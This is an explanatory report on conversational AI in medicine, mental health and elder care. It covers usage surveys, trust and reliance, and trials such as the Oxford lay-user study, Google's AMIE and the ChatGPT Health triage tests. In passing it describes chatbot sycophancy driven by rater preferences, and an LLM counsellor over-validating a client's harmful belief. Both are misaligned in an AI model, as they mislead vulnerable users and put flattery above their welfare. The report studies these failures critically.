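# Conversational AI in medicine, mental health and elder care: what people expect and what the systems do

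## What do people expect of a machine that talks like a carer?

Conversational AI is software that people talk to in ordinary language, by text or voice. People use it to ask about symptoms and test results, to work through therapy exercises and, increasingly, for company. Some developers build it into phone lines and robots for older people. Most current systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces a reply piece by piece. Doctors, therapists and care workers also do much of their work by talking, and their patients have learned what they usually do besides talk. For example, a doctor who suggests a drug has normally asked about allergies first. A chatbot can talk the same way without doing those other things. The expectation gap is the difference between what a user believes the system can or must do and what it does.

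### How a chatbot produces a reply

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Nothing in that loop checks a sentence against a medical textbook, although many products now run a web search and add the results to the text. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes false but plausible statements, known as hallucinations, as a side effect of the design.

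A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. People write examples of good replies and rank alternative replies from best to worst, and the developers then adjust the model towards the kind of reply the raters preferred. Ouyang and colleagues described this method in 2022, and much of a chatbot's manner comes from it. Raters tend to like courteous, sympathetic and thorough replies, so training rewards sympathy as well as accuracy, and sometimes sympathy over accuracy. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A patient who receives a kind reply about a frightening test result therefore cannot infer that anyone has noticed the result.

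The company that runs a chatbot writes instructions, usually hidden from the user, which the software places before the first message. These instructions can make the same model talk like a tutor, a nurse or a girlfriend. The model itself retains nothing between replies, so the software sends it the instructions and the conversation so far at every turn. If it seems to remember something from last month, the product has stored a note and inserted it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context). The largest current models can take in many hundreds of pages, which is enough for an evening's conversation but not for a year of daily ones, so the software has to drop or condense the older parts. A penicillin allergy that someone mentioned in March may be missing from the text the model receives in June.

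Instructions can also lose force over a long exchange. Reani and Tian (2026), in *LCAM*, cite research on "goal drift", in which LLM-based agents moved away from their assigned objectives as competing material built up. That research was on agents carrying out tasks, so applying it to a months-long conversation with a lonely person is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

### The products and the people who use them

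General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not built specifically for care. Purpose-built systems do one care task, such as taking a medical history. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) note in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* that purpose-built mental health chatbots typically follow a set structure, such as cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, whereas general-purpose chatbots will talk about anything. A system embedded in a clinic comes from a hospital or practice, whose staff can follow up on what patients tell it. Companion systems, including the apps Replika and Character.AI and some robots, are mainly for company and continuing conversation.

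Users do not keep to these boundaries. OpenAI first offered a separate health area inside ChatGPT to a limited group, and found that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. In July 2026, the company let US users connect medical records and draw on them in any conversation (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Jialin Liu and Siru Liu, 2026) treats consumer systems with a sustained health role as a separate category, because they use what people disclose about their health, often with no professional between the system and the user.

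By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. These include questions about decoding medical bills and appealing against insurers' refusals, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Surveys better show how common the habit is. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a chart from a February survey that asked about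 "medical advice", puts the share lower, at 20%. Wording probably explains much of the difference, since a person who asks what a lab value means may not think of the answer as advice.

Fewer people use chatbots for emotional support or company. In the February survey, 10% of US adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts these figures at 20% and 7% for adults under 30, and at 2% and 1% for those aged 65 and over. Roughly three-quarters of the oldest group never use a chatbot, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*.

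British figures look much higher. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They found that 20% had tried an AI companion, nearly a third of them only once or twice, and that 31% of weekly LLM users turned to LLMs at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. The true shares are likely lower, because they recruited through an online panel and 93% of their respondents had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

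People may use chatbots for emotional support without expecting much from them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think the reverse. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support the most, yet 49% of them expect harm.

### Why fluent, warm talk raises expectations

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your" and returned the sentence as a question. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He had not expected such a simple technique to have this effect, and he spent much of his later career warning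 about it.

In one experiment from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's research programme, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when another machine did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the wider results: people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured a machine on their own "team", even while they denied that computers deserved social treatment. This finding is usually called "computers are social actors". The experiments mostly involved single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules, so they show that the social response occurs but provide little evidence of how strong it is after months with a system that stores personal details.

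Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human understanding, feeling or intention to a machine, varies from person to person. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) lists the need for social contact as one motive for it, because people without human company are more inclined to find company in things. If so, the people companion systems are meant for are also the most inclined to attribute human qualities to them.

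Very few users mistake the machine for a person. When Enock and Margetts asked weekly users how human-like their chats felt, 45% answered "slightly", 36% "moderately" and only 5% "completely". People respond socially to these systems anyway. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite systems more trustworthy, even where the politeness has no social function. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants' trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot that many of them described as warm and attentive. The paper credits both the warmth and how well the chatbot worked, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two. Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that users also mistake length and fluency for accuracy.

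### What a person may assume

A patient can describe a headache badly to a nurse because the nurse will ask about whatever is missing, but a chatbot may answer the question as the user put it. OpenAI trains its models to ask for missing context and reports gains, which implies that they need training to do so. Nurses also keep notes, while what a chatbot retains depends on settings the user may never have opened. OpenAI warns that even a linked medical record can still list a drug the patient has stopped taking.

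A nurse may also notice danger that the patient has not mentioned, from signs such as pallor or slurred speech, and can then call an ambulance. A text chatbot has only the typed words, and it can do only what its operator has arranged. It may show a helpline number, or it may escalate, which means passing the conversation or a warning to a person who can act. Some consumer products have nobody to escalate to.

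Jialin Liu and Siru Liu argue that users may take an empathetic tone as evidence of confidentiality or professional accountability. The main US health privacy law generally covers only health providers, insurers and similar bodies, and the firms that work for them, so it doesn't cover many conversations with consumer chatbots. Clinicians also owe patients a legal duty of reasonable care and can lose their licences for neglecting it. Recent lawsuits over adolescent self-harm have raised the question of whether chatbot companies owe users a comparable duty, but no general rule yet settles it.

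Some people want a chatbot because it lacks part of the human relationship. In the Reddit posts that Huang and colleagues analysed, users valued being able to talk to a chatbot at any time, anonymously, without being judged or owing a favour in return. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 18% of adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. A person can be glad that no human is listening and still assume that somebody would step in if things went badly wrong.

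Reani and Tian offer terms for the ways a conversation can fail such a user. Their Layered Cognitive Alignment Model (LCAM) has five layers, one for each thing a user needs from a conversation. At each layer, the system can do too little ("underfit") or too much ("overreach").

| Layer | What the user needs | Underfit | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | To notice what matters | A warning buried in dense text | Formatting that scatters attention |
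| Semantic | To share a meaning with the system | Undefined terms | Assuming too much about the user's intent |
| Affective | A fitting emotional tone | Coldness | Simulated intimacy, sycophancy |
| Cognitive | To reason with the answer | No trade-offs, vague uncertainty | Replacing the user's own judgement |
| Ethical | To know the system's authority and limits | Hidden limits | Paternalistic refusal |

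Reani and Tian apply LCAM to a published test by Iftikhar and colleagues (2025), in which a simulated client told an LLM counsellor that her father may have wished she had not been born. The chatbot restated the belief in validating language, and the client's view of herself got worse. Licensed psychologists called the reply over-validation. Reani and Tian class it mainly as cognitive overreach, because it replaced the reflection a therapist would have encouraged, but they also find affective and ethical overreach in it. A reviewer looking only for coldness or factual errors would have passed the reply. LCAM is still a conceptual scheme, and Reani and Tian have not shown that two people would classify the same conversation the same way.

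### When should a person follow the advice?

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, the standard account of trust in machines, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and calibrated trust makes people more likely to rely on the system where it performs well and not otherwise. Later researchers turned the idea into a four-cell table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 people who each ask a chatbot one health question.

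| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | 60: appropriate reliance | 20: under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong (20) | 15: over-reliance | 5: appropriate self-reliance |

Each rate takes its own row as the base:

- over-reliance rate = 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 75%
- under-reliance rate = 20 ÷ (60 + 20) = 25%

People in the example follow right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 75% of the time, so they are not telling the two apart. Somebody who followed everything would act on right advice in 80 cases out of 100, but would also follow all the wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 100%. A good average outcome therefore cannot show that people relied on the advice appropriately.

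The table still doesn't show what people would have decided without advice. If the researchers had asked everyone for a judgement first, they might have found that 40 of the 80 people who then got right advice were already right, and that 20 of the other 40 switched to the right answer. Of the 20 who got wrong advice, 10 might have been right at first, with 5 of those switching to the wrong answer. The advice would then have corrected 20 people and misled 5, raising the number of right answers from 50 to 65.

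*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the same two quantities for real physicians, across 736 answers to cases. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the LLM's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right kept their answer against its wrong advice 64.6% of the time. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%), but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Part of that gap may arise because physicians already inclined to agree with the LLM read the source more generously.

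Lay users are less able to check the answers they get. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that most research on reliance uses tasks with verifiable answers, while a person with a symptom often cannot verify the answer, and the important decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly feel able to tell true from false health information in its answers, but the poll did not test whether they can.

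Over-reliance and under-reliance may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers in India, treats over-reliance as worse. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance can do as much harm. Much depends on what other help is available. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. These people may have nowhere else to get advice if they reject a correct answer.

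## Why do people with a medical chatbot do worse than the chatbot on its own?

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to describe it, read the reply and decide what to do. Most tests of medical LLMs skip these steps by giving the model a complete, tidy case to answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) included these steps, and most of the models' accuracy at naming conditions disappeared.

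### The Oxford trial

The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults through a paid online panel between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

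Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and naming any one of them counted as a correct answer. The underlying conditions ranged from the common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

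Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searched the web before replying) or a control group. Controls could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
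|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

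On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of their answers when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Their medical knowledge was the same in both cases. One reason for the drop is that participants often passed on only part of the scenario. Another may be that the researchers had asked each model to name every relevant condition, while a participant might ask only whether to worry.

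The second drop is bigger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of final answers included one. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, participants left out the correct suggestion about half the time. They also had to sort through wrong suggestions, since the models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so people's judgement added less than five percentage points.

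Controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of controls did. Controls were also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions.

Chatbot users and controls, who relied on their usual sources, did not differ significantly in how well they chose a level of care. That choice usually matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. Across all groups, 43% of responses matched the doctors' choice, against 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed (under-triage). The models alone reached only 56.3%, so a participant who always copied a model's choice would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

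### What happened in the conversations

The researchers read 30 of the 1,800 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

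Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer the model towards one explanation. Another user held back a symptom to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single incidental term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

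In the most alarming example, two people given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. The difference in advice was therefore not arbitrary, though Bean and colleagues treat the replies as inconsistent answers to near-identical messages. The first reply was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can also mean meningitis.

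Some users judged the advice by its tone. When asked to justify a choice, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled errors well. One participant with the kidney-stone scenario corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms, and reached the right answer. A sample of 30 conversations can reveal kinds of failure but gives only a rough idea of how common each one is.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

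Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60%. But a model's score on a condition poorly predicted how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

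The team then replaced the human participants with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, and ran ten conversations for each pairing of model and scenario, or 300 in all. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human figures. They also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

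The simulated results barely showed which scenarios would give real people trouble. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. A developer who relied on either test would have had little warning of what happened with real users.

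### Do the results still hold?

All three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before replying. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether better models would lead to better results for real users.

Better models will probably affect the two drops differently. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for missing details, which should recover much of what people leave out of their first message. Whether people then act on the right suggestion depends on how the reply presents it and how much they trust it. A newer model might help here too by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since the doctors in the physician study described earlier often kept a wrong answer despite an LLM's correct advice.

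A trial in mainland China tested models from 2025. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial register entries, the trial (NCT07250516) aimed to recruit 6,360 participants and ran from April to July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, gave a first diagnosis and level of care, and then answered again after using DeepSeek (v3 or the reasoning model r1) or a search engine. The first answer provides a baseline that the Oxford trial lacked. The researchers also tested 33 experienced doctors and several models alone on the same vignettes.

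The register entry gives no results, but it describes different exclusion rules for the two groups. The researchers excluded anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but only those who finished in under three minutes in the search group. If hurried users get less from a chatbot, this difference would make DeepSeek's results look better.

Another objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. They were paid £2.25 and had no pain and nothing at stake. A real patient can answer questions that the vignette's writer never thought of and has more reason to press for a clear answer, though illness and fear could also make the conversation worse. Acting cannot easily explain why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than controls, because the controls were acting too, but it does make the absolute percentages a poor estimate of how patients would do. The comparison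 with "usual sources" is also dated. AI-written summaries in search results were still limited in 2024, so a control group today would probably read a good deal of LLM output as well.

Cotte and colleagues studied real patients who used a different kind of tool, an AI symptom-assessment platform. They examined what patients intended to do after using it and what care they actually got. According to Cheng's (2026) summary for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

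### A symptom checker that helped

An earlier randomised trial compared ChatGPT with the symptom checker Ada, which normally asks users a series of questions and suggests possible causes and a level of care. In March 2024, researchers in Berlin showed each of 600 laypeople in Germany one of 27 vignettes, based on descriptions patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, and then chose again.

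The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

In this trial, the researchers entered the complete vignette into both systems in advance and showed participants only the results. Participants couldn't leave out a symptom or ask a leading question, but ChatGPT still didn't help them. Missing information therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the Oxford result. Either ChatGPT's advice was little better than people's own guesses, or people did not follow it when it was right.

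Interviews with another 24 people give some support to the second explanation. Some trusted Ada because it was an approved medical device, and distrusted ChatGPT because they could not tell where its information came from. The Berlin team chose Ada because it was among the best performers in earlier tests, so the result does not apply to symptom checkers in general.

### When the system leads the interview

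Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is an LLM-based system that interviews the patient, so the patient does not have to know what to mention. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment.

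The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra medical training. After 50 conversations, slow responses led the team to switch to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Throughout the chat, the software maintains a summary of the patient, a working list of diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan. It uses these to choose its next question, and takes the patient through five phases:

1. **Intake:** AMIE establishes rapport and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
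2. **History taking:** it asks about symptoms and medical history, choosing questions that fit its working diagnoses and fill gaps.
3. **Diagnostic validation:** it asks further questions to tell the remaining diagnoses apart, then summarises the case and invites the patient to correct it.
4. **Assessment:** it presents possible diagnoses and options tentatively, as things to discuss with the clinician.
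5. **Wrap-up:** it checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat.

The second and third phases address the first drop in the Oxford trial. If a patient doesn't say where the pain is, the chatbot should ask. Physicians who later reviewed the conversations rated nearly all of them favourably, and gave unfavourable ratings mainly for gaps in family or past medical history. The clinic's doctors compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student.

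A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing. The physician had instructions to stop the chat if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient, cleared up any confusion and corrected errors.

No supervisor stopped any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Conversations that weren't stopped could also still contain errors. Supervisors spoke up three times, according to the preprint, once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

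Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google on 8 October 2026, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, that the study had since appeared in *The Lancet*. Accounts of the journal version give a higher count of corrections. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* (2026) reports one hallucination and five conversations in which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. The journal version may apply a broader definition of a correction to the same conversations. Hits Radio also reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious.

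The preprint's 100 patients and the journal article's 98 come from the same group. Of 114 people who started, seven dropped out over protocol or device problems, five over system failures, and two because they turned out to meet an exclusion criterion. That left 100 who finished the chat. Two of them then missed their appointments because one was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit and the other had recovered. The analysis covers the remaining 98.

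To judge AMIE's diagnoses, three physicians reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. The 90% figure overstates how useful the list is, since a patient given seven possibilities still has to work out which one to take seriously.

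The reference diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE either. In 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so it often rested on the judgement of a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list before the visit. Accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. That could be because the list influenced the clinicians or because those cases were easier.

Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE and the clinicians about equally on diagnosis and on the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record in addition to AMIE's transcript.

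Of the 44 survey responses from clinicians who had read a transcript before the visit, 75% called it helpful and 57% said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise one and send the patient to hospital. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Participants had to speak English as their primary language and use a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Supervisors noted that older participants often needed longer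 because they typed slowly and had more medical history to report.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, accept that the study cannot support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over the clinic's normal workflow because it had no control group. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that because the study was closely supervised, it is also unclear how safe the approach would be without that supervision.

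AMIE's patients also had less to decide than the people in the Oxford trial, because they already had an appointment with a clinician who would sort through the possible diagnoses with them. The Boston study is good evidence that a system can collect a usable history from real patients. It did not measure whether the same patients, alone at home with AMIE's list, would have picked the right diagnosis or gone to the right place for care.

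## How safe is the medical advice itself?

People who call a chatbot's medical advice dangerous may mean that it often gives wrong answers, that people often follow its wrong answers, or that it injures people. These are separate quantities, related like this:

injuries = answers given × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people follow × share of those that cause an injury

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a million answers and 5% of them are dangerously wrong. If people follow a fifth of the wrong answers and one in a hundred of those injures somebody, there are 100 injuries. If people follow half of them and one in ten injures somebody, there are 2,500 injuries at the same error rate. Most of the available research measures only how often answers are wrong. This calculation also leaves out the injuries that right answers prevent.

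### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate health area within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than those cases needed.

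The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added measurements such as lab results and vital signs. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

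Every prompt asked for a short explanation and one letter:

- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

The prompt also told the system to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had independently set the right answers from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half the vignettes were borderline, and for those they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

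In the other half, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It chose correctly in 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases, but in only 35% of A cases and 48% of D cases. The errors in the A cases were all over-triage, such as sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor. Over-triage wastes time and money but is usually less dangerous than missing an emergency.

The 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to only four vignettes. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In that scenario, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health often described the warning signs correctly, then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that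 it recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but misses those that are still developing.

After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the error rate was 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% for the original two is an estimate of how many real emergencies the system would miss, because the researchers chose the cases to test particular weaknesses rather than sampling them from real patients. The reviewer also pointed out that 960 responses sounds like more testing than it was, since most of the variations barely changed the answers.

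In borderline cases, the share of responses that differed from the system's baseline choice rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when friends or family had played down the symptoms. Of the 40 responses that differed, with or without such remarks, 21 were less urgent and 19 were more urgent. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level of care the physicians accepted, so most of the changes did not make the advice unsafe. In clear-cut cases, the remarks had no significant effect. Race and gender had no significant effect either, although there were too few errors to rule out a substantial difference.

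The crisis messages were more erratic. ChatGPT can show a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline below a reply. The team tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills got the banner all 16 times, but the banner never appeared when the team added normal lab results. The banner is separate from the model's reply, so its absence does not mean that the reply ignored the danger. In the clear-cut psychiatric cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in only 1 of 64 responses.

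OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions and was still improving the model before releasing it beyond a limited number of users. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, thought that tidy, complete vignettes probably made the system look better than it would with real patients, who leave things out.

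### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the prompt affected the result. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they used six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran all 60 original vignettes, but only in the baseline condition, with no remarks from relatives and no barriers to care.

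They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. When the models answered in free text, two LLM judges converted the main recommendation into a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level of care, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
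|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six percentage points, while under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the best and worst formats. The free-text answers account for much of this. When the judges marked an emergency answer as under-triage, they always scored it C, only one level too low. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has nothing between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"), so the judges often scored this advice as C. When the models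 had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D all 12 times.

About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The test scored the first message as the final decision, but in a real conversation the patient could reply with a glucose reading and get firmer advice.

A separate experiment used an asthma case that the team had produced. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while both Claude models recommended it in all 25 runs in either format. The effect reversed with the original asthma vignette, which gave only symptoms. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none of 12 with patient-style wording and free text. Requiring a letter can therefore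 hide good advice in one case and produce better-scoring advice in another, so no standard correction can be applied to a published error rate.

These results do not support the claim that chatbots miss half of emergencies, because that rate depends on two illnesses and changes greatly with the format. The results also don't overturn the Mount Sinai result, because ChatGPT Health did give those 33 answers in January. In the baseline condition, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, but four answers are far too few to distinguish a 25% error rate from a 52% one. Its overall accuracy on the 60 baseline vignettes was 80.0%, close to the 81.8% for the six models.

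The six models clearly did better than ChatGPT Health on one case. With the original prompt, they sent the asthma patient whose case included measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16. The Mount Sinai team's log lists the small model GPT-5 mini as the basis of ChatGPT Health, so the difference may come from model size as much as age. A product's hidden instructions matter too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician, it reached 90% accuracy in a single run.

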